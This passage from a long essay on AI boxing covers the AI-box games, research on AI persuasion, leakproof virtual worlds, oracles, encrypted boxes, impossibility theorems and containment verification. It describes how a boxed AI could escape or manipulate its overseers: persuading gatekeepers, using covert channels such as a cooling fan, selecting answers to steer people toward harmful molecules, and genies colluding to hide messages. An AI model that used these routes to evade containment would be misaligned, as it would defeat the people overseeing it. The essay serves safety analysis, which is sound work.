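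Afterwards, neither player may reveal anything but the outcome unless both consent. In a message of 9 July 2002, Yudkowsky said he didn't want readers to look over a transcript and decide they wouldn't have fallen for it. He also didn't want anyone else to know "the human root password". Secrecy also lets both players behave in ways that would embarrass them in public.

### Who let the AI out

Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean in July, and both released it. McFadzean knew about Russell's game but didn't regard it as proof. Before his own game, he said he couldn't imagine anything even a transhuman AI could say to get him to let it out.

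People later offered Yudkowsky much larger sums, in one case $5,000, if he could persuade them to release the AI. He played against three of them after checking that they could afford to lose the money. The first released the AI and the other two refused. He then stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

Justin Corwin ran 26 trials of his own. Bloom and Multicore report that Corwin approached his subjects, whereas Yudkowsky's subjects had approached Yudkowsky, and that Corwin's trials had no time limit. They say that both men got their subjects to release them in many trials, but not all.

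| Games | Gatekeepers | Terms | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, March 2002 | Nathan Russell | At least two hours; $10 to the gatekeeper for refusing | Released |
| Yudkowsky, July 2002 | David McFadzean | At least two hours; $20 to the gatekeeper for refusing | Released |
| Yudkowsky, three later games | People who had offered him large stakes | At least two hours; thousands of dollars to Yudkowsky for a release | One release, two refusals |
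| Corwin, 26 trials | People Corwin had approached | No time limit | Many releases, some refusals |

Other people have since played the game. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* is one gatekeeper's account of a two-hour game under much the same rules.

The two refusals in Yudkowsky's later games might mean that gatekeepers hold out better when giving in costs them more money. If so, the $10 and $20 games made release look too easy, because a real gatekeeper would have far more at stake than $5,000. But Yudkowsky thought the later players were mostly curious and, unlike Russell and McFadzean, not sincerely convinced that a transhuman AI would fail to persuade them. Three games can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the different players.

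### How good the evidence is

Yudkowsky describes the results as "strictly anecdotal evidence". He won three of his five games. The five gatekeepers were not a random sample of some larger group, and even if they had been, a standard 95% confidence interval for that group's release rate would run from about 15% to about 95%. Yudkowsky's policy in 2002 was to play only people who wanted to use a box to contain transhuman AI and who said they couldn't imagine being persuaded. This made his early wins more striking, because his opponents were sure of themselves. But they also took superhuman AI seriously enough to spend two hours discussing it with him, and a bored security guard might have been harder to persuade.

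Corwin's trials show that the result didn't depend on Yudkowsky's talent. They don't establish how often gatekeepers in general would release the AI either, because Corwin chose whom to approach and could keep talking for as long as a subject would listen.

Secrecy makes all of Yudkowsky's results harder to interpret. In the forum discussion *AI in a box*, Arepo (2011) argued that a good argument should survive being made public, and that hiding it gives the games an air of stage magic. Arepo suspected a trick that would work only on someone unprepared for it. Another forum participant replied with Yudkowsky's earlier statement that there was no special trick and that he did it "the hard way". Outsiders can't check this, or tell whether the gatekeepers gave in to something a real AI could use or to something that works only between two people who know they are playing.

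The protocol suggests that players publicly announce a game and its stakes beforehand, and that a gatekeeper who releases the AI confirm the release in a digitally signed message. Both steps would make the games easier to trust without revealing the conversation. Hal Finney, one of the protocol's readers, proposed to Yudkowsky that other people first question the gatekeeper in public and suggest reasons not to release the AI, which would at least show how committed the gatekeeper had been. Yudkowsky also admitted losing two games with large sums at stake, which makes it less likely that he arranged his wins with friendly opponents.

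Release is easier in the game than from a real box because the gatekeeper knows that no AI is present and that nobody will die if the answer is yes. But it is also harder, because the AI player is only human, has about two hours instead of months, and can't count an accidental escape as a win. Five games and 26 trials can't show which differences matter more. A refusal is particularly weak evidence that a real box would hold, since it shows only that one human player failed.

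### What follows from a single release

Even one honest win by the AI player disproves the claim that no determined person would ever open the box because of words on a screen. Russell and McFadzean were apparently determined, and both opened it. Their confidence beforehand was a poor guide to what they would do after two hours of conversation, so the drug company shouldn't rely on its chemist's promise never to give in.

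This matters to a security engineer even if release is rare. Suppose the chemist talks to the AI once on each of 250 working days a year, and each conversation independently has a 1% chance of ending in release. The chance of at least one release during the year is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 92%. If the chance per conversation is 0.1%, the yearly figure is still about 22%. The assumption of independence is doubtful, though. A chemist who has refused 100 times may be someone who would refuse every time, while another might give in on the first day. The company can't estimate its yearly risk from the games because they don't establish the chance of release per conversation.

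The experiments also provide little evidence about groups of gatekeepers. Yudkowsky listed several variants for others to try, including a committee in which every member, or a majority, must agree to release the AI. In another, the gatekeeper can physically release the AI but has no right to. He recommended allowing much more time for these variants and said he didn't have that time himself. Arepo suggested using several gatekeepers who can talk to the AI only as a group, must be unanimous, and hold strongly opposed beliefs, so that an appeal to one person's convictions would put off another.

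If the AI had an even chance of persuading each gatekeeper, it would have a one-in-eight chance of persuading all three, provided their decisions were independent. The chance would be higher if one argument worked on all of them, or if a persuaded member helped persuade the others. This is why Arepo wanted people who disagree with one another. A company that hired three like-minded chemists might gain very little from the extra two.

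*What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* raises a related doubt, arguing that Yudkowsky would be very unlikely to talk a prison guard into releasing him within a few hours, because guards seldom let prisoners go even when the prisoners are cleverer than they are. The comparison is fair, but unlike the gatekeeper in the game, a guard has no right to free anyone, would face punishment for doing so, and may have to get the prisoner past colleagues at the front door.

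In *The AI Box Experiment*, a thread on a game company's forum, Byzantine Laser draws the lesson that people with little or no contact with the AI should control its links to the outside world. The drug company could follow this advice by letting the chemist read the files while an engineer in another building, who never sees them, holds the key to the network room. Even if the AI completely persuaded the chemist, the chemist could not open the box. A superhuman AI might get the chemist to try to persuade the engineer, but the chemist would be less persuasive than the AI. Neither the 2002 games nor the prison comparison shows how often that would succeed.

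### Measuring how far AI changes people's minds

Since 2025, researchers have run large experiments with control groups and with actual AI systems as the persuaders. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale before and after talking to a model about one issue for an average of nine minutes. The models were instructed to win them over to a particular side. Participants who talked to the most advanced models moved about 9 to 12 points further towards that side than people who had no such conversation. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

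GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word written message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. This supports the concern about letting a gatekeeper talk freely with an AI instead of just reading its reports. Giving the models information about the participant mattered much less, adding under half a point on average. Training models with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points, so a simple extrapolation gives no sudden jump to irresistible persuasion. But that trend comes from models available by mid-2025 and can't establish what a superintelligence could do. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the methods that made models more persuasive made their claims less accurate, so a gatekeeper has good reason to have someone else check what the AI says.

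Letting an AI out of its box is an action, and someone whose opinion has changed may still not act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether AI could persuade people to act by asking 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The study used newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other, compared with a conversation about a neutral topic. The conversations lasted seven minutes on average.

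These are large effects, but they came mainly from people who already supported the cause and hadn't yet acted. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. These results suggest that a gatekeeper who already half believes the AI deserves its freedom may be a greater risk than one who firmly opposes releasing it. Signing a petition also takes little effort, and no employer has forbidden it. The researchers caution that their results may not carry over to decisions with higher stakes.

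A human played the AI in Yudkowsky's games, so it matters whether AI systems are now more persuasive than people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes four experiments that randomly assigned people to an AI persuader, a human persuader or an AI that discussed a neutral topic. The human persuaders included elite debaters, some of them coached. The AI was more persuasive on British policy questions, and the fourth experiment tested persuasion with real money that participants could give to Save the Children. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites earlier work in which AI systems were more persuasive than political consultants and people with an incentive to persuade.

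Comparisons of AI and human persuasion don't always favour AI. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reports a 5,267-person experiment comparing conversations with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to human campaign advertisements lasting 30 to 60 seconds. The chatbot had no consistent advantage, and the advertisements did slightly better on one of the two pooled measures. Video may give people an advantage that they lose in text. If so, limiting a boxed AI to text would weaken it somewhat, although Yudkowsky's games also used only text.

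None of these experiments measures the chance that a gatekeeper would release an AI. Their participants hadn't resolved beforehand to refuse, and they had little to lose by changing their minds. The results are also averages, so a shift of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10, or that one person in ten moved by 100 and the rest didn't move at all. In the first case a firm gatekeeper would still refuse, but in the second the company would have to know which of its staff could be persuaded.

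Training might help gatekeepers resist persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two experiments, with final samples of 1,992 and 1,216 Americans, in which some participants read a warning about AI persuasion before talking to a model that tried to change their views. The warnings cut the model's effect by about 46%. A company could easily give its gatekeepers a similar warning and repeat it, but this wouldn't make them immune. Russell and McFadzean knew exactly what the other player wanted, and they still let the AI out.

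## Why a useful box lets something out

Suppose nothing the AI writes could persuade the drug company's chemist to open the box. The company would still send some of the AI's molecules to a laboratory and eventually give one to patients, because that is why it built the AI. An AI is worth running only if people use its output, and using it changes what they do. The AI therefore affects the outside world even if it never leaves the box. The company could prevent this by ignoring every file, but then the AI would be useless.

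This argument shows that a useful box is never fully closed, but how much harm can get out depends on how much choice the AI has over its output and on whether anyone can check that output without trusting the AI.

### A leakproof world

In a 2010 article on the singularity, Chalmers worked through the dilemma for an AI that lives in a simulated world. *The Singularity*, his reply to 26 commentaries on the article, defines the singularity as a rapid rise to superintelligence in which each generation of intelligent systems creates more intelligent ones. Chalmers thought people should use a virtual environment inside a computer to confirm that an AI was benign before giving it free access to their world. The AI could do whatever it liked in the virtual environment without acting directly on anything outside. A 2009 blog post, *the leakproof singularity*, reports a talk he gave that year and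 lists his rules: create the AI in simulated worlds, go slow, accept no external input, and allow no "red pills". The last rule refers to the film *The Matrix*, in which a red pill lets people out of a simulation.

Chalmers concludes that a truly leakproof singularity is impossible, or at least pointless. People have to observe the virtual world to learn anything from it, and any information they observe has leaked out and affected them. They will also keep some means of giving the AI more access, since many of the benefits would come from connecting it to the internet or to machines. An AI that knew enough about its observers could influence their decision to grant that access without talking to them, just by behaving inside the simulation in a way that made them want to let it out.

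Chalmers therefore adds a second condition, that information about people must not leak in. The designers shouldn't talk to the AI or let it read what people have written, and they should remove any quirks of the virtual world that hint that it was designed, or by whom. He doubts that they could find every hint, and he expects that a superintelligence that wanted to leave would almost certainly succeed.

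The AI safety researcher davidad is more hopeful about the second condition. In *Side-channels*, davidad argues that developers can stop a task-specific AI from learning particular facts about, say, human psychology or virology. They must train it only on inputs that would be just as likely in a universe where octopus minds with a different chemistry had built it. They must also run it in a fairly simple sandbox with no clock, network access or source of randomness. davidad doesn't expect developers to do either by default.

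This could work for an AI that proves theorems, because the octopuses would presumably have the same theorems. It is harder for the drug designer, because data about kidney disease are data about human bodies, and even a list of known molecules reveals which ones chemists thought worth studying. Language models fail Chalmers's condition because developers train them on enormous amounts of human writing.

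Chalmers still recommends virtual worlds for the first systems at and somewhat above the human level. He thinks people could watch such systems for a while without giving them control, and that this is almost certainly safer than starting with robots. If an AI turned out badly, people could leave it isolated. He warns that switching off the simulation might amount to genocide if the AI was conscious, but people could slow it down while they worked on others. If the AI turned out well, they could allow limited communication and then wider access. Under this plan, people use the box to examine the AI and face the full dilemma only when they want it to work for them.

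### How much twenty answers can carry

A company might try to make the leak very small by allowing the AI only yes-or-no answers. One answer carries one bit, enough to distinguish two possibilities. Each further answer doubles the number of possible sequences, so 20 answers can convey any one of 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, messages.

Twenty bits can spell only one four-letter word, at five bits per letter, but they are enough to pick one item out of about a million. Suppose the company has a numbered library of 1,048,576 molecules and keeps asking the AI whether the best one is in the first half of those that remain. After 20 answers, one molecule is left. Suppose also that ten molecules in the library would pass the company's tests and do serious harm years later. A random pick would land on one of them about once in 105,000 tries. An AI that could identify them and had the goal of causing that harm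 could land on one every time, and the chemist would see only 20 short answers.

A narrow channel thus limits the AI's ability to explain or argue much more than its ability to select. The danger of the selection depends on how people plan to use the result. If the company used the same 20 answers to choose the colour of a label, even a hostile superintelligence could do little with them.

### Yampolskiy's safe questions

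In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2012) replied to Chalmers with a protocol that might delay the harm from a superintelligence while letting people benefit from it. The protocol restricts the questions as well as the answers. He defines a safe question as one a person could answer without the AI's help. He imagines a scientist with two possible cures for cancer, each of which would take about three years of work to develop and test. The scientist thinks they are equally likely to work and asks the AI which to try first, and the AI answers with a single bit.

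Suppose exactly one of the cures works. A scientist who picks at random will find it after either three or six years, or four and a half on average. An honest AI would shorten the search to three years, and a hostile one would lengthen it to six. Yampolskiy considers the question safe because people get the cure in either case. Many people could die during a three-year delay, but the scientist knows in advance that a wrong answer can't cause any greater harm. Yampolskiy also suggests that a group of experts review each question before anyone asks it.

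That assurance gets weaker as people ask more questions. Each question about the molecule library was a choice between two halves that looked equally promising, and the company could in principle have answered it by testing the molecules itself. If the company had made all 20 choices by tossing a coin, it would almost never have ended up with one of the ten harmful molecules. A hostile AI could lead the company to one of them in 20 answers, and experts who reviewed the questions one at a time might see nothing wrong with any of them.

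The definition also rules out many of the questions people would most want a superintelligence to answer. If nobody could find a cure for a disease without the AI, asking the AI for one isn't safe. People would be tempted to relax the rule a little at a time, especially after a long run of good answers.

In his later essay *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy calls secure long-term confinement unlikely and hopes that the protocol will give researchers a little more time. He also warns about covert channels, which carry information although nobody designed them to. An AI that controls a processor's cooling fan could use it to send Morse code. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), who wrote guidelines for building AI containers, expect these to let researchers study an AI with only a "certain level of safety" against leaks, manipulation and cyberattacks.

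### What an oracle's makers restrict

In their 2012 paper on oracles, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom considered a less confined AI, one that may answer open questions in ordinary language. This makes it much more useful than an AI that outputs only single bits, but its makers need other protections. LessWrong Wiki's *AI boxing* lists methods that this paper and Yampolskiy's discuss. The methods guard against different dangers, and each leaves some risk unaddressed.

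| Restriction | Danger it reduces | Danger that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Physical isolation, with no control of any machinery | The AI acts on the world directly. | People carry out harmful advice for it. |
| Limits on what passes between the AI and people | The AI makes long arguments or sends hidden messages. | The AI still selects among the answers it may give. |
| Regular resets of the AI's memory | The AI learns a questioner's weaknesses or builds up a plan over many conversations. | The AI arrives at the same plan afresh each time. |
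| A virtual world between the AI and the real one | The AI shows bad intentions only after it has real power. | The AI suspects a test and behaves well until it is over. |
| Control over the AI's motives | The AI wants something other than to answer well. | The makers get the motives wrong. |

Only the last restriction, a form of motivation selection, affects why the AI gives one answer rather than another. An earlier version of the oracle paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, calls oracles strictly safer than general AIs but "not particularly safe", because people could still fall for traps and manipulation or come to depend on the oracle. Dependence can be dangerous even if the oracle means no harm. After ten years of good molecules, the drug company might have no chemists left who could design one or recognise a bad one. The gatekeeper would still read every file but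 would have no real basis for rejecting any.

Correct answers can do harm too. An oracle that tells a poisoner which compound is hardest to detect is working as designed. To prevent this, the people outside the box would have to control who can ask it questions.

Even an oracle whose only goal is accuracy might have a reason to influence its readers. Suppose an investor asks whether a certain bank will fail this month. If the oracle answers yes and the investor spreads the news, customers may withdraw their money and make the answer true. If the oracle answers no, the bank may survive. Both answers could be accurate, so the goal of accuracy doesn't determine which one the oracle gives. It might favour the answer with more predictable consequences, regardless of the effect on the bank's customers.

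A counterfactual oracle avoids this problem by choosing its answer as if nobody would read it. For example, a random device might erase one answer in 100 before anyone sees it, and software would later score the erased answer against what happened. The oracle would earn no score for answers that people read, so it would gain nothing by influencing readers. People could use the other 99 answers.

This design still depends on the AI caring only about the score. It also needs an outcome that can be observed whether or not anyone reads the answer. A prediction about whether a bank will fail meets this condition, but a molecule the AI proposes in an unread answer has to be made and tested before it can be scored. An automated laboratory would have to do that, which would give the AI a new way to act on the world.

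### Proofs that a machine can check

The best way out of the dilemma is to ask only for output that people can check without trusting its author. Mathematical proofs come closest to this. In Lean, a program that checks proofs, the author writes each step in a formal language, and a small core program checks that the step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier results. It applies the same rules to every proof, including one written by a hostile superintelligence.

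AI systems now produce major results in this form. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron (a shape with flat faces). The proof passed Lean, as Sophie Huiberts (2026) reported in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* On the same day OpenAI settled how many steps a computer needs for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. In the standard linear-circuit model, the answer for n data points is about n times the square root of log n. This result also has a machine-checked Lean proof, which Andreas Maier (2026) covers in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...*

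Mathematicians can accept these theorems without knowing the goals of the AI that proved them. They still have to trust the checker's code and the computer that runs it, and make sure the formal statement means what they think it means, since an AI that wrote its own definitions could prove something true but irrelevant. But a statement is usually far shorter than its proof, and people can write it themselves before asking the AI for anything.

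A valid proof might still be dangerous to read. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2010) imagined asking a hostile genie in a bottle to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. A filter can reject every invalid proof, but a theorem can have many valid proofs, and the genie could choose one that also contained a threat or a trick. If there were 1,048,576 valid proofs, the choice among them would carry 20 bits of information, as much as 20 yes-or-no answers.

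People can avoid this by reading only the filter's verdict, which tells them whether the genie has found a proof. They must also prevent the genie from controlling when the verdict arrives. A yes-or-no verdict that could come in any second of a ten-minute period would have 1,200 possible forms, or slightly more than ten bits. In Christiano's design, the filter always reports after exactly ten minutes.

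A mathematician who wants to understand the theorem needs the proof itself, so Christiano tried to reconstruct it from verdicts. People would ask one genie for a proof one digit long, another for a proof two digits long, and so on until one succeeded. They would then ask whether any proof of that length began with 0, and continue digit by digit. They would free each genie that produced what they asked for and destroy the others. A proof of ten million binary digits would take about 20 million questions. Christiano thought a cleverer method could extract a proof a trillion digits long with about 80 questions. It would use roughly 40 to find the length by repeatedly halving the range, and another 40 to add random conditions until only one proof of that length met them all.

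In a note added to the post, Christiano conceded that the scheme doesn't work at all. It assumes that each genie cares most about its own release and so will give a proof if it can. Readers objected that the genies might cooperate without communicating, by each predicting what the others would do. They could hold back the short proofs until the questions reached a length with room for a hidden message. Christiano admitted he couldn't prove that a rational AI would act otherwise. The scheme failed because it relied on a prediction about the genies' choices, though the filter itself would have worked as he intended.

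### Christiano's encrypted box

An earlier post, Christiano's *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010), is about preventing unintended leaks from the box. A computer with no network connection still gives off heat and radiation, and Christiano found it hard to say what a superintelligence could do with them. He proposed running the AI under fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer run an encrypted program while learning nothing about it except its length. The output is also encrypted, so nobody can read it without the secret key.

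If the encrypted AI could affect its surroundings in a way that a computer could detect, an observer could use that effect to tell it apart from an encrypted harmless program, which would break the encryption. So if the encryption is secure and people keep the key well away from the AI, running the AI has no detectable effect until someone decrypts something.

Christiano wanted to use this box to obtain a friendly AI from an unfriendly one, which he called Hal. Hal would write the code of a new AI, and people would destroy Hal. A program would test the new AI for friendliness while it was still encrypted, and people would decrypt one bit to learn the result. If the new AI passed, they would run it and decrypt only its output.

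Christiano concedes that the known encryption methods were very inefficient, and he calls his technique a quarantine "at great expense". He also concedes that certifying an AI as friendly is probably incredibly difficult. Any use of the box requires an automatic screen on the output, strict enough to leave the AI too little room to do harm. If a problem has several solutions, the AI can influence people by choosing which one to give them. He still defends the quarantine itself, and hopes it at least makes boxing an AI look less than catastrophic.

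The first comment on the post criticizes the friendliness test. The commenter thought it very unlikely that people could verify an AI given to them by a hostile superintelligence but couldn't build a friendly AI themselves. Proofs of friendliness were meant to help well-meaning programmers keep an AI's goals intact as it changed itself, and checking an enemy's finished work would take much stronger methods. Another participant replied that people were also very unlikely to be able to build a friendly AI before a hostile one, and that if both claims are right, "then we are in trouble". In that case, even if the encryption held perfectly, people would still have no safe way to use Hal's answer.

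Christiano said in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* that he didn't think boxing was a good idea and would much rather never come close to a hard takeoff by an unfriendly AI. He gave reasons to study it anyway: people may not control when such a takeoff becomes possible, and careful work on boxes might teach them how to design fundamentally safe AIs. He also thought they might need the box only briefly, because they could use the AI's solutions to reach a more stable situation.

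### Questions without a checker

Software can't check most of what people want from a powerful AI the way it can check a proof. For example, it can't confirm that one of the drug designer's molecules will make patients well. The company can find that out through a clinical trial without having to trust the AI, but a trial takes years, puts participants at risk and can miss serious harm. If a drug kills one patient in 1,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has about a 5% chance of seeing no deaths from it. If the harm takes 15 years to appear, a five-year trial will miss it however many people take part. Regulators can accept these gaps partly because the people who design drugs aren't trying to exploit them, but a hostile AI might try to.

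A government that asked a boxed AI for a tax policy would have even less evidence for judging it. It could try the policy in one country, over years in which many other things changed, so it would never see what would have happened without the policy. Its citizens might also disagree about whether the result was a success.

People can test a large program, but they can't try every input. Even a small piece of code that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and a computer that tried a billion every second would need about 10²² years to finish. A machine-checked proof can cover every input, but only for the properties someone has written down. A proof that a hospital's software never crashes and always calculates doses correctly doesn't show that it keeps patients' records private. To get a complete guarantee, people would have to list everything they cared about, including harms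 nobody had thought of yet.

One commenter on Christiano's encrypted box suggested giving the AI only the parts of a problem whose answers people can securely verify. The drug company could ask for a faster way to simulate binding, along with a proof that it always gives the same results as the old method, and let its chemists choose the molecules. The company would be much safer from a hostile AI, but it would lose the AI's judgement about which molecule to make.

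## What proofs and tests can show before release

Before the drug company connects its AI to the automated laboratory, it wants some assurance that the box will contain the AI and that the AI will behave well. A well-known theorem sometimes cited as ruling out any such assurance is correct, but too narrow to do so. Engineers can now prove useful facts about a particular box. They can prove far less about the AI inside it, and the AI's good behaviour during testing may reveal little about its goals.

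### A checker for every program

Alfonseca and colleagues treat a superintelligent machine as a program R that receives an input D, the state of the world, and acts on the world according to its output. They call the machine containable if some control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict that running R on D will harm people, and lets it run otherwise. Such a strategy needs a function, Harm(R, D), that correctly determines in finite time, for every program and every input, whether running the program will harm people. The function must do this without harming anyone, so it can't run the program in the real world and watch.

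Their proof that no such function exists depends on the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed in the 1930s that no procedure can do this for every program and input. Suppose a program called Halt always gave the right answer. A programmer could then write another program, Contrary, which reads the text of any program, uses Halt to predict whether that program would stop when given its own text, and then does the opposite. When Contrary reads its own text, it runs forever if Halt predicts that it will stop and stops if Halt predicts that it will run forever, so Halt is wrong in both cases.

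Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect harm checker would solve this impossible problem:

1. Take any program T and any input I. T only calculates and has no connection to the outside world, so running it harms nobody.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I and then, if T ever finishes, does something that certainly harms people, such as opening a valve on a tank of poison gas.
3. HaltHarm harms people if T stops, and harms nobody if T runs forever.
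4. Apply the harm checker to HaltHarm. Its answer reveals whether T stops.
5. This works for every T and I, so the harm checker would solve the halting problem. No program can do that, so the harm checker can't exist.

T could search for a counterexample to a mathematical conjecture and stop only if it finds one. To predict whether the valve will open, the checker would have to settle that conjecture and every other conjecture that can be put in this form.

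To apply the result to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it can simulate any other program, that its input can include any program's data, and that at least one operation available to it harms people. They conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem. They also cite Rice's theorem, which extends the result to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. One such property is superintelligence, so they suggest that people may not even know when a superintelligent machine has arrived.

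### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out a single method that is right about every program, but it still allows proofs about individual programs. For example, it is easy to prove that a program that prints "hello" and stops will not open a valve. The drug company has only one system to check, and it can choose a design that makes checking easier.

A problem with no general solution can still be solved in particular cases, as one of the paper's own examples has since shown. A busy beaver is the program that writes the most symbols before stopping, among all programs of a given size. No general method can identify busy beavers. In their 2016 preprint, Alfonseca and colleagues reported that the record for programs with five internal states was 4,098 symbols, written in 47,176,870 steps, and that nobody knew whether about 40 programs of that size would ever stop. In 2024 an online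 collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge worked through all the remaining programs and produced a machine-checked proof that the record holder was the busy beaver for that size.

The definition of containment is also very strict, because a control strategy fails if it ever stops a harmless program. The drug company could tolerate some false alarms. It might use a checker that spends a day looking for a proof that a program is safe and blocks the program if it finds none. The theorem doesn't rule out such a checker, which would block some harmless programs, perhaps including most of the useful ones.

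Alfonseca and colleagues expect this loss of usefulness to be too great to accept. Engineers have verified restricted kinds of program for uses such as train scheduling, but a superintelligence would have powerful sensors and take in the state of the world. The authors think it would need both to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change. They may be right, but this is a judgement and doesn't follow from the theorem.

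The proof also has little to do with boxes. Its first step assumes that an isolated program can't hurt anyone, which amounts to assuming a perfect box. The proof then shows that no method can predict, for every program, whether it will use a harmful operation, such as opening a valve, once it has access to it. An engineer who disconnects the valve doesn't need that prediction, because the program can no longer open it.

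The theorem does not favour safe goals over containment either. Suppose a checker could tell, for every program, whether it would ever pursue harmful goals. A programmer could write a program that runs T on I and, if T finishes, sets out to poison everyone. The checker's answer would again show whether T stops. A general test for friendliness is therefore impossible for the same reason as a general test for harm, and in both cases designers must instead prove things about a particular system they have chosen.

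The theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is limited and a checker could in principle follow a program through every state the machine can be in. In practice there are too many states to check. A memory of 300 bits has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

### A proof that ignores the AI's goals

In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) prove properties of the software between an AI agent and the world. Their proof allows the AI to do anything on its side of that software, so they don't have to predict its behavior. They compare their method to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which fall under gravity when active control fails, whatever the cause.

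An AI agent acts through a framework, a program that receives the action the AI has chosen and either carries it out or rejects it. Suppose the drug company's framework accepts only three types of action: submitting a design, ordering a chemical, and running a reaction. Its policy allows orders only from a list of 200 approved chemicals and limits each reaction to 10 millilitres. The company wants to prove that the framework will never carry out an order or reaction outside these limits.

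In the proof, the AI is a procedure with nothing inside it, and it may return any action of the permitted types at any time. The proof has to hold for every possible sequence of these actions, so it covers a helpful AI, a hostile one and one that acts at random. It also covers any such sequence that a more intelligent AI might choose.

Moon and Varshney write the policy as a condition Π(s, a, e, s′), where s is the state of the framework before a step, a is the action the AI chooses, e is the event that results at the boundary, and s′ is the state afterwards. A rejected action produces an event with no outside effect. They then describe the framework twice, once as a simple abstract model and once in the detail of the working software, and prove three things:

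- Every step of the abstract model obeys the policy, whatever action the AI chooses.
- The two descriptions start in matching states, and for every step the detailed version can take, the abstract version can take a matching step with the same action.
- When a step in the abstract version obeys the policy, the matching step in the detailed version does too.

It follows step by step that the detailed version always obeys the policy. This doesn't require predicting what the AI will do, or even whether it will ever stop, so the halting problem doesn't arise. The software only has to answer questions such as whether a chemical is on the list, which it can do quickly.

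Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a very small framework for building agents, using four types of action. The policy lets an agent read files only inside its own workspace, use only approved tools, and take no more than a set number of steps. Language models wrote the formal statements and proofs, and Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, checked them. Each check took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. Widely used frameworks offer many more types of action, and Moon and Varshney leave the question of whether the method will scale to them for future work.

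The guarantee is stronger when the list of permitted actions is narrower. If the AI may run any command on the computer, a proof that it can take only permitted actions guarantees very little. The guarantee also doesn't cover what a message means. The drug company could expect the following from a successful proof.

| What the AI might do | What the proof would establish |
|---|---|
| Order a chemical that isn't on the list | The framework rejects every such order. |
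| Make a poison from approved chemicals | Nothing, unless the policy has a rule against that combination. |
| Exploit a fault in the operating system or hardware | Nothing, because the fault lies outside the model. |
| Describe a poisonous molecule as safe | Nothing, because the framework doesn't judge whether a description is true. |
| Persuade the chemist to add a chemical to the list | The framework will follow the new list. |

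Moon and Varshney acknowledge these limits. They assume that every effect the agent can have on the world passes through the framework, and they recommend an ordinary sandbox underneath in case that assumption fails. They also exclude truthfulness, deception and manipulation from the method's scope, so it does little to help the drug company's chemist, who still has to read a file and decide whether to believe it.

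Errors in the policy are harder to notice than errors in the proof, because the checker catches only errors in the proof. Moon and Varshney found an example in their experiments. When a standard template for the safety property didn't fit an agent, and the model writing the formal statement could see the agent's code, the model left the relevant entry blank. The rule then applied to an empty list, where no item could break it, so the checker accepted the proof. The result also passed three further checks meant to catch worthless specifications. The company could have held a valid proof that didn't cover the danger it had in mind.

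### Proved libraries and a compromised network

Two results from late 2026 seem to conflict. One suggests that developers will soon be able to prove much of their software secure, and the other suggests that AI can break into a carefully defended network.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that its model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, or collections of reusable code. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a software verification company. Claude started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. It turned the tests into mathematical statements and proved them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the property as finishing normally, with no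 crash, memory error or failed internal check, for every input under 64 megabytes.

Claude's work also exposed bugs that years of testing had missed. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than two gigabytes of memory, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a news report in Russian. People can accept these results, like OpenAI's proofs, without trusting the AI, because a separate program checked them.

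The proofs apply to programs that do one thing at a time, on a mathematical model of one kind of processor and of the Linux operating system. Anthropic stresses that verified software can still have bugs outside the stated properties and assumptions. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) quotes a tester who took a program with a correctness proof and ran it 105 million times. The tester found no memory errors in the program itself but found two bugs, both in places the proof didn't cover.

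The second result came on 1 December 2026 from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong controls and no deliberately planted way in. Security specialists spent five months designing, building and securing it. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

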